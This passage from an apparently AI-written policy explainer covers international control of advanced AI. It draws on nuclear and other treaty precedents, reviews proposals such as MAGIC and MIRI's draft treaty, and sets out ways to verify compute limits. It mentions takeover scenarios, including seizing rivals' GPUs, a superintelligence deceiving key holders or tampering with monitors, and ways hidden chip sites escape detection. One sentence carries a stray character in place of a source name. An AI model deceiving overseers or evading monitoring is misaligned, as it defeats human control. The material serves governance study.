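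The situation is more favourable than in 1946 in one respect, since nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up. This advantage, which Bohr's timing also had, would disappear once someone built one.

### Whether any plan could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. One was the order of steps, and another was that any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to the Soviet state's survival. American officials expected their monopoly to last and seldom looked more than about ten years ahead, so few feared an arms race enough to give up the bomb. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

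Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would not have overcome these obstacles. In their view, success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, rough military equality between the two powers, or leaders who worried far more about the long term.

Soviet documents mostly support that verdict. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in late 1946. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject inspection altogether. On 7 November Molotov proposed calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. The Soviet position was therefore more flexible than it had looked in June. But Holloway does not think the cables prove that either man considered an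 agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

The evidence that Stalin would have rejected international control is strong for 1946 but weaker for 1944. He ordered his crash programme only after Hiroshima, and nobody had made him a serious offer before then. He knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies, so American silence can only have fed his suspicions. Roosevelt and Churchill refused to make an earlier offer, so the idea was never tested. It might well have failed too, since it would not have changed Stalin's hostility to foreign inspectors.

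### Narrower bargains that lasted

Governments have since agreed on several more limited arrangements, and each survived because its members got something they wanted.

| Arrangement | What members accept | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA (1957) and Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Countries without nuclear weapons renounce them and admit inspectors | Civil nuclear technology, neighbours bound by the same rule, and a promise of disarmament talks |
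| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory (1954) | Contributions in proportion to national income | Machines that no member could easily afford alone |
| ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency (convention signed in 1944) | Common technical and safety rules | Airlines that can fly safely across borders |
| Intelsat, a satellite communications organisation (1964) | Joint ownership, with votes weighted by investment | A share in satellites that most members could not launch |
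| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Scheduled cuts in chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | A protected ozone layer and continued trade with other members |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the only one of these in which Cold War rivals jointly restricted a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967. They could agree because the treaty mainly restricted other countries, and both wanted to keep the bomb away from West Germany, among others. Many of the countries that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons had American or Soviet protection. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

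CERN avoided the problem of military advantage by excluding military work. Its convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, so a member loses little when another learns something. Each member has one vote, regardless of how much it pays.

Between the world wars, many people feared that aircraft would destroy civilisation, and there were proposals to put aviation under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that these proposals may be the next-best comparison after the atomic ones. At the Chicago conference of 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed international ownership of the main air routes. Other governments refused, and the conference produced common rules instead. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an airline, but its members can keep an airline out of their airports. Since 1992 the United States has stopped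 airlines from adding American routes if their home country's safety oversight falls below ICAO's standards.

Intelsat let the United States lead without deciding everything alone. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the American member had 61% of the votes. Major decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than that, so the United States could block a proposal but needed partners to pass one. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited each member to 40% of the votes on the governing board. The Soviet Union stayed out until 1991 and helped found a competing system, Intersputnik. Intelsat therefore shows how a leading country can share a valuable technology with its friends, but not how to bring in its main rival.

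The Montreal Protocol is the closest example of all the major producers accepting a limit on their own activity. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest, endorsed an international limit in 1986, partly because rules that applied to everyone would create a market for the substitutes. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them switch. The Soviet Union got a clause that let it count factories already under construction towards its baseline.

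Members also agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive as membership grew. Suppose that joining costs a country 2 units, and that staying out costs it 0.5 units for every tenth of the world market that members close to it. Joining becomes the better choice once members make up more than 40% of the market. A few large economies can therefore bring in the rest by joining first.

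### Applying the bargains to AI

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" can mislead, because the IAEA's inspectors look mainly for the diversion of nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build weapons. The nuclear powers choose which of their civil plants to open to inspection, and the agency's safety standards are mostly advisory. An exact copy for AI would inspect countries without frontier developers and leave the United States and China largely alone. Supporters generally want a much stronger agency that could inspect the leading laboratories and hold them to safety rules. They also have to say what inspected countries would get in return. Most countries could be offered access to chips and advanced models, much as countries without nuclear weapons were offered civil nuclear technology. The United States and China already have both chips and models, so they would have to value the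 limits on each other enough to accept inspection.

A "CERN for AI" would be a joint laboratory, but CERN's founders deliberately avoided work with military or commercial value, and superintelligence would have both. CERN is also much smaller than Stargate, with an annual budget less than 2% of what Stargate's backers plan to spend each year. A joint laboratory would suit AI safety research much better, since members could publish the results without giving anyone a weapon.

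Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis go further in their 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. A global moratorium would apply to everyone else, though companies could still build narrower systems. As with the similar Acheson-Lilienthal plan, any large project outside the consortium would be an obvious violation, but the leading countries would have to hand over their best systems before they could be sure that others had stopped. The proposal deliberately sets aside political feasibility, the problem that defeated the 1946 plan.

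Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2025 that Intelsat is a neglected model for an international project to build AGI. They consider it a closer analogy in some ways than CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI, like communications satellites, would have mainly commercial uses. They think Intelsat left both the United States and its allies better off than if the United States had acted alone. The proposal is more realistic than MAGIC because it offers the leading country continued leadership. But in AI, the equivalent of Intersputnik would be a second project to build superintelligence. An AI Intelsat could reduce competition among democracies while giving China more reason to hurry, unless the members also offered China terms for joining or for mutual limits.

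Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager compared ways of governing powerful technologies and found only one international approach with a strong precedent where military uses are involved. This approach, which they call "NPT+", combines a ban on the technology's spread with norms about how those who have it may use it. For AI, this could mean preventing most actors from obtaining the most dangerous models, while the countries that have them agree, for instance, not to give them control of nuclear weapons. This would help prevent misuse but do much less to prevent a loss of control, which could begin during training in one of the countries allowed to keep developing these models. Those countries would also have to accept limits on development, as the superpowers later did for nuclear weapons in separate arms control treaties.

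The Montreal Protocol suggests a different approach, in which countries give up one dangerous kind of AI and keep the rest. Members could refuse to sell chips or cloud computing to countries that stayed out. Narrower systems would be the substitutes, and much depends on whether they could supply most of the medical and economic benefits people expect from superintelligence. DuPont could expect to sell its customers another refrigerant, but a company whose investors are paying for superintelligence may not accept a weaker system as a replacement.

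### Altman's endgames and the debate at the United Nations

In October 2026 Sam Altman described three possible "endgames" to OpenAI's staff, according to accounts of a report in The Information. The first is an international agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would enforce safety standards. 龙 reports that Altman favours this option and said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which endgame to promote. *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (The News International, 2026) lists audits before release and independent checks at every frontier laboratory among the agency's tasks.

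Altman called the second the "Demis plan", after an idea Demis Hassabis proposed about a decade ago. The main laboratories would merge or pool their work in something like CERN, which would supply new models to participating countries. In the third, the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement uses its new economic power to take everyone else's computing power and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. Altman called this option terrible and said he included it only for completeness.

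He named the third option after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, but the name is a misleading description of Yudkowsky's policy. Yudkowsky has used destroying the world's GPUs as an example of a drastic act that could stop others from building dangerous AI, but he now campaigns for an international ban covering every company. Some OpenAI employees took the label as a criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its leading figures.

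The third endgame also has a nuclear precedent. While only the United States had atomic bombs, several American generals, and even some internationalists, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting them, but Truman did not do so. The unelected leaders of a company with a decisive lead in AI might face a similar temptation.

Altman has publicly supported an international agency since 2023, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI would make sacrifices to get one, because he is unwilling to give up the company's competitive edge before one exists. A draft proposal that lists what OpenAI would give up would be a better sign of commitment.

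Calls for international control were common around the UN General Assembly in September. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argued that governments had managed global dangers ranging from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and should now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported a similar appeal from a candidate for secretary-general. The declaration led by Finland and Norway added to this pressure, but the United States, where most leading developers are based, rejected international governance.

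Russian scepticism has a different basis. Vadim Kozyulin, of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because checking compliance would be technically almost impossible. He cited military secrecy, the number of users and the ease of building AI into other systems. That is a serious problem for a general ban on AI, but a limit on the largest training projects would cover far fewer sites, and inspectors might be able to monitor their chips.

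### Objections to international control

China could reasonably suspect that an agreement would lock in an American lead. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a similar concern about nuclear control in 1946, when Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". Countries without frontier developers might object to both superpowers, as some non-nuclear states object to the privileges of the five nuclear powers.

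Intelsat's members made the first terms temporary and reduced the leader's share later. This works for satellites, but a country that controlled a superintelligence might become too powerful for anyone to hold it to a promise to renegotiate, so the safeguards would have to exist before the system did. Members could put the necessary chips in several countries, as the consultants of 1946 proposed for nuclear plants, and require the consent of several governments before a training run. But if the agreement broke down, each host could seize its share and start a race, so spreading the chips protects against domination but makes a breakdown more dangerous. A common limit on how capable anyone's AI may become avoids much of this problem, because nobody may build a system that would make a lead permanent.

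A joint laboratory also concentrates power. Whoever controlled it could have an advantage over every government, and an error in its safety work might go unnoticed because no competitor would be using a different method. Supporters can reply that the alternative is a handful of private companies, and that a laboratory with no rivals has no need to neglect safety to stay ahead.

The laboratory's founders could also divide the power to approve dangerous steps. Suppose five governments each hold a key, it takes three to authorise the use of a system, and each government has a 10% chance of acting corruptly. If they act independently, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%. But they might not act independently, since allies influence one another and a superintelligence might deceive all five in the same way. Dividing control is therefore a much better defence against a coup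 by people than against a system that is already out of control.

Treaties bind states, but governments can apply them to AI companies through national law, as they already do with other private businesses. Airlines follow ICAO's rules, and chemical companies followed the Montreal Protocol's limits. The American member of Intelsat was a private corporation, Comsat, which Congress had created for the purpose. However, governments may not be willing to use this power. The News International reports that the White House task force on superintelligence has so far focused on rules for reporting security breaches, hacks and rogue models. It has not set limits on what companies may build. Companies should be at the negotiations because they understand the technology, but they should not have a veto over limits on their own work.

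Finally, international institutions may be too slow. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and AI companies release new models every few months. An agreement can move faster if it starts with few members and leaves technical details for later. Intelsat began under interim terms while governments negotiated the permanent ones. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all members, without each country having to ratify a new treaty. An AI agreement could similarly let a technical body lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. These measures would not help if superintelligence arrived before governments signed an agreement, which is a reason to settle the simplest limits early.

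### Reading a draft agreement

Anyone who receives a draft agreement should first work out what each party would give up. Duties that apply equally to everyone can require very unequal sacrifices. A freeze on the largest training runs, for example, would deny the leader a chance to pull further ahead and the follower a chance to catch up. Officials in each country should list what they think the other side would lose, then compare the two lists. If a company or government would lose nothing, the draft probably does not restrict the activity that makes that party dangerous.

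The order of steps in an agreement should depend on what each side would lose if the other walked out the day after each step. Steps that both sides can match and undo belong early, such as declaring large data centres or pausing a defined kind of training for a few months. Steps that nobody can undo, such as sharing training methods, belong late or not in the agreement at all. A draft repeats Baruch's mistake if one side has to reveal its secrets before the other accepts any limit, and Gromyko's if the leader has to disarm before anyone can check on the follower.

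The last question is what each party gets and when. Safety from a shared catastrophe may be enough for a government that believes it could not control superintelligence, but one that expects to control it will want more, such as secure access to chips, a share of the profits or a vote on what the most capable systems may do. Members should receive these benefits throughout the agreement and lose them if they cheat. The draft should also show why each important country would be better off in the agreement than outside it, given that country's own view of the risks.

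## Controlling inputs and verifying compliance

A government that accepts limits on its own AI will want to know whether its rivals are keeping to theirs. Software is easy to hide, so most proposals involve checking physical inputs, especially chips. Nuclear inspectors similarly measure how much plutonium a government has, since they cannot observe its intentions.

### How nuclear safeguards work

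Under nuclear safeguards, a country that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons first tells the IAEA where its nuclear material is and how much each site holds. Operators record what arrives, leaves and stays, and inspectors check these records against the material by counting and weighing containers and taking samples. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved or opened anything.

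The inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more). These figures differ from critical masses (the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction) because they allow for losses in manufacturing. Some critics think a bomb would need only an eighth to a half as much.

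Inspectors need to measure only some of a site's material precisely. Suppose a site has 200 containers and the government has taken a little material from ten of them. Inspectors who carefully measure 41 containers at random have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If the government had emptied a single container, the same sample would have only about a 20% chance of including it, so inspectors also make quick, rough measurements of many more containers. Plants that handle powders and liquids are harder to check because no measurement is exact. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1% amounts to 8 kg.

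Inspectors also have to find a loss in time for other countries to respond. The IAEA estimates how long a well-prepared government would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb:

| Material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

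The time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, though *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the agency may allow more time if it has concluded that a country has no secret nuclear activities. In practice, inspections typically happen every one, three or twelve months. Even monthly inspections could come too late to catch someone who had diverted metal.

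### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The accounting has a good record. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known case of a government trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under these comprehensive safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb built secret sites instead. Iraq came close to building one while under IAEA inspection, and did part of the secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The world learned how far Iraq had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

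The negotiators of the original system left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, and partly because governments would not let inspectors roam freely. After 1991 the IAEA began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It started testing for traces of nuclear material in the environment and using satellite images. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

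Baker reports no known major failure of safeguards that include an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Iran is the only country known to have seriously tested the system. Inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian sites, but other governments had told them about at least some of those sites. The IAEA still relies heavily on such tips. For 2021, it had not finished evaluating whether there was undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 countries with both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

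### Watching from a distance

Cold War rivals first tried to verify agreements without entering each other's territory. Seismologists can often tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault and makes stronger surface waves than an explosion of similar size. But in the early 1960s seismologists could not reliably identify small tests, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year. Khrushchev offered two or three and regarded anything more as spying.

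The two governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty of August 1963 greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, as the superpowers then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. An AI agreement could fail similarly if it covered only activities that are easy to see, such as releasing a model to the public, and left out training and use inside a company.

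Detection has since improved. A network of about 300 stations now monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles, and it detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. A very small test, or one inside a large cavity that muffles the shock, might still go undetected. The comprehensive test ban the network was built to enforce has not yet taken effect.

Satellites made the first limits on long-range missiles possible in 1972. The Soviet Union still refused inspections, so the SALT I agreements relied on what each country could see for itself. Satellite images showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, so the agreements limited launchers, and both sides fitted more warheads to each missile.

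### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Each side told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors counted them and watched them being destroyed. American inspectors also lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, because it made a permitted long-range missile that looked similar to a banned one. They could check vehicles leaving the gate but could not enter the plant. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

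A complete ban made this work easier, since a single banned missile proved a violation. Later treaties allowed a limited number of long-range weapons, so inspectors had to count warheads without learning how they were designed. The host opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, which hid their details but let inspectors count them. Inspectors will need a similar method to check an AI training run without seeing the weights.

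Inspectors under the INF Treaty visited only declared sites, and the parties relied on satellites and spies to find hidden missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American intelligence had apparently detected the violation, but that did not make Russia stop.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

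The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. When the Soviet Union broke the convention, it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory, but they had no right to visit it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow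 strip downwind of the laboratory. An inspector with access to hospital records could have made the same map in 1979.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not detect cheating and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

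The American objection had some force. Microbes reproduce, so there is no "significant quantity" to account for, and a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory. But visits can still be useful. British and American experts who toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 left convinced that the programme was making weapons, even though their hosts tried to hide it. They knew where to go from what the 1989 defector had told the British.

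Inspectors can count AI chips, as they count containers of uranium, but model weights are more like microbes, because one missed copy is enough to make more. Most verification therefore has to happen before a dangerous model exists.

### Uranium and chips compared

| Property | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Mines and plants in many countries | One company makes almost all the most advanced chips |
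| Accounting | Inspectors weigh and sample bulk material | Inspectors can count numbered items |
| Telltale traces | Enrichment leaves distinctive particles | Heat and electricity use, which other industries share |
| Civil and forbidden uses | Reactor fuel usually needs more processing before it can go into a bomb | The same chips can serve customers or train a banned model |
| Time needed to switch | Days to a year | Possibly hours |
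| Use from a distance | Impossible | Customers can rent chips over the internet |
| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum | Falls as training methods improve |
| Product | Each bomb needs its own material | One set of weights can be copied without limit |

Governments could watch the few factories that supply AI chips much more easily than all the world's uranium mines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

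The most serious disadvantage is how quickly a data centre can switch to a prohibited use. A government that diverts low-enriched uranium still needs months to make a weapon, but a data centre that answers customers' questions one day could be training a banned model the next. Annual or even monthly inspections would therefore be far too slow.

### Why a compute limit loses its value

Most proposals set a limit on the number of operations used in training. The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. For a run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 of these chips at 40% utilisation, the sum is:

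10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or nearly ten months

The run would take a month with 100,000 chips but eight years with 1,000, so a limit on operations can in effect exclude small operators.

However, developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. One widely cited estimate is that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three every year; other estimates are as high as six. The table shows how many H100s it would take to train an equally capable model in the same ten months.

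| Years from now | Threefold gain each year | Sixfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 280 |
| 3 | 370 | 46 |
| 4 | 120 | 8 |

Better designs let bomb-makers use less plutonium, but only down to a physical minimum, so the IAEA doesn't need to lower its significant quantities every year. The compute needed to train an AI model of a given capability keeps falling. An agreement with a fixed limit on training compute would therefore allow more capable models each year, and one that kept lowering the limit would have to police more and more people.

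The projection is uncertain because the estimates are averages from a period when thousands of researchers were working on the problem with growing amounts of compute, and because some methods save much less on small runs than on large ones. Progress might slow if large experiments stopped. It could also speed up if AI did more of the research, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest is already happening.

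### Finding the chips and watching them

In a 2023 study of how AI agreements could be verified, Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale training could be reduced to ones that nuclear inspectors had already managed, provided that engineers and governments prepared first. Engineers would have to develop ways to check chips that were secure, affordable and did not expose private data. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend later.

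Baker points out that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. IAEA inspectors started with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Cost need not be a great obstacle either. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, roughly a thousandth of what Stargate's backers plan to spend each year. But Baker was considering rules for very large training runs in data centres, and the table above suggests that such rules could quickly become inadequate.

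Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a documented chain of custody for chips, in which each company records where it stores components and to whom it passes them. Factories would have inspectors and cameras to check that nobody was making extra chips. In data centres, inspectors could measure chips' power use and network traffic for signs of training, which usually requires much more communication between chips than answering questions does. Developers could also keep records of a training run, and inspectors could repeat a randomly chosen part of it to check that the result matches.

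Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight such proposals and divided the problem into watching the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think that the first two are manageable, and that the search for hidden chips will fail first as dangerous training needs fewer of them. Their estimates assume that nobody is trying to conceal the site:

- A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. One computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above this size in its sample.
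- A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel. The program missed all four of the data centres in its sample that were below 10 megawatts.
- A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses about as much electricity as an ordinary mid-sized business.

If efficiency triples each year, the 10,000-chip run in the example would fit on 1,000 chips in about two years and on 100 chips in about four. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, those reductions would take roughly 15 months and two and a half years. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that satellites alone will not remain useful for long.

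Concealment makes the problem worse. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. They cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but the owners of perhaps a million chips would still be unknown. Most of those chips are presumably doing ordinary work for small companies, but a million would be enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000. Intelligence agencies may know much more about these chips than public researchers do.

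Koopmanschap and Barten look only at technical feasibility and do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is probably the hardest political problem. The nuclear record offers little help, because the recognised nuclear powers choose which plants to open to inspectors. They can also withdraw material from safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Equipment that monitors an AI must also withstand tampering by that AI, so power meters on a separate network would be safer than software running on the same computers.

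### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty so far comes from MIRI, the institute behind the study of Szilard's secrecy. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main rules are:

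- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring. Smaller runs are free of restrictions.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.
- Governments restrict research that would advance general AI or make the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars.
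- Members may respond to violations with sanctions and, if those fail, by disrupting the project.

These limits are very strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the permitted number of operations, and training OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took about five times. Other proposals would allow up to 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times as many as this limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high might be impossible to correct.

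The draft restricts research as well as chips because gains in efficiency would undermine the 16-chip rule. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so small owners pose little danger at first. But if efficiency tripled each year for three years, the same chips could then produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep inspectors out of people's homes once consumer computers become powerful enough to train such models.

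Limits on research are much harder to verify than limits on chips. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and assumes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Keeping track of that many people is manageable, but the Soviet biological weapons programme kept its secrets with a similar number of staff. Tracking scientists also gives governments a power they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a greater threat to freedom.

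A government with a large data centre could also break the agreement very quickly, because 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing chips and chip factories, after which a government that cheated might need a decade to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips running so that people could keep using existing AI. The agreement therefore depends on continuous monitoring and a fast response.

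The draft proposes introducing the rules in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Baker's history supports this approach, which is also more realistic than asking for everything at once. However, delay is more harmful in AI than it was in nuclear arms control. It took six years after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme to agree on the Additional Protocol. If the compute needed for a given model fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of more than 700 in that time. Early stages should therefore include the steps that are hardest to take later, especially a register of existing chips.

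The draft is also becoming outdated. It concentrates on training because it assumes that existing models are safe to use. It acknowledges that if a model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require more intrusive inspections. Negotiators starting now would need to decide which models trained in 2026 are still safe to run.

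### Export controls and smuggling

Suppliers can also restrict a technology without the consent of the countries they want to keep it from. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called COCOM. It helped keep Soviet computing behind the West's, but members quarrelled over lost sales, and companies sometimes cheated. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers and misdescribed it in their export papers. The authorities learned of the deal from an employee of a trading company involved in it.

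Nuclear exporters formed a similar group after India tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Their controls slowed several countries down. But the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan built a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network bought many parts separately from companies that did not always know what the parts were for.

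The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has had to close one gap after another since then. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that in May the Commerce Department confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences. Chinese companies may have been able to buy chips through subsidiaries for 18 months before that, although some officials dispute that there was a gap.

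A new rule that took effect on 19 November covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing one training run between several sites. The rule also covers chips already abroad, whose owners may need permission to start renting them to a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

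The limit is low enough to hinder frontier training, since 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. But they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the MIRI draft would allow anyone, in about 39 days. The rule is meant to keep China behind the United States. It would not prevent superintelligence, because the United States could still build it, and so could China with its own chips. The rule also removed an earlier control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, which the government had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

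There is substantial evidence of smuggling, although much of it consists of allegations. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports that intermediaries allegedly sent China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s. Complete servers cost more per chip, so the true number may be much lower, but it would still be enough for several sites the size of the one in the worked example. The new rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers likely smuggling routes.

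Export controls can help prepare for a treaty because they make companies record who owns and uses chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, which is similar to the declaration that begins nuclear safeguards. But controls aimed at China also give it a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the supply chain will be less concentrated and harder for outsiders to monitor. Sharing controls with China under a treaty would avoid this conflict, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that this arrangement would survive a member's decision to break it.

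### What each method would miss

| Method | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts at declared sites | Missing or replaced chips | A site that nobody declared |
| Monitoring of chip use | A training run disguised as ordinary work | Hidden chips, and dangerous models that need little training |
| Satellites | New data centres above about 10 megawatts | Smaller or disguised sites, and what any site is computing |
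| Electricity records | Large, steady and unexplained demand | Private generators, or a site inside a factory that already uses a lot of power |
| Tracking from the chip factory | Diversion of new chips | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Export licences | Open sales to banned buyers | Smuggling, front companies and chips made at home |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams, or research done mainly by AI |

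Several weak detection methods can be strong together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellites have a 10% chance of finding a hidden site, electricity records 20% and whistleblowers 50%. If the three work independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one finds it. A government that hides a site underground, gives it its own generator and staffs it with trusted officers could defeat all three at once, so the real figure would be lower.

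Even with perfect detection, governments need time to respond. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Diplomats then had 14 years before the country's first nuclear test and still failed to prevent it. If a banned AI training run takes three days, an alarm on the second day leaves almost no time for diplomacy. Some researchers therefore want chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, so that a government breaking the agreement would lose the use of its chips without anyone sending inspectors or imposing sanctions. Engineers have not yet shown that these locks could withstand a state that has the chips and plenty of time to take them apart.

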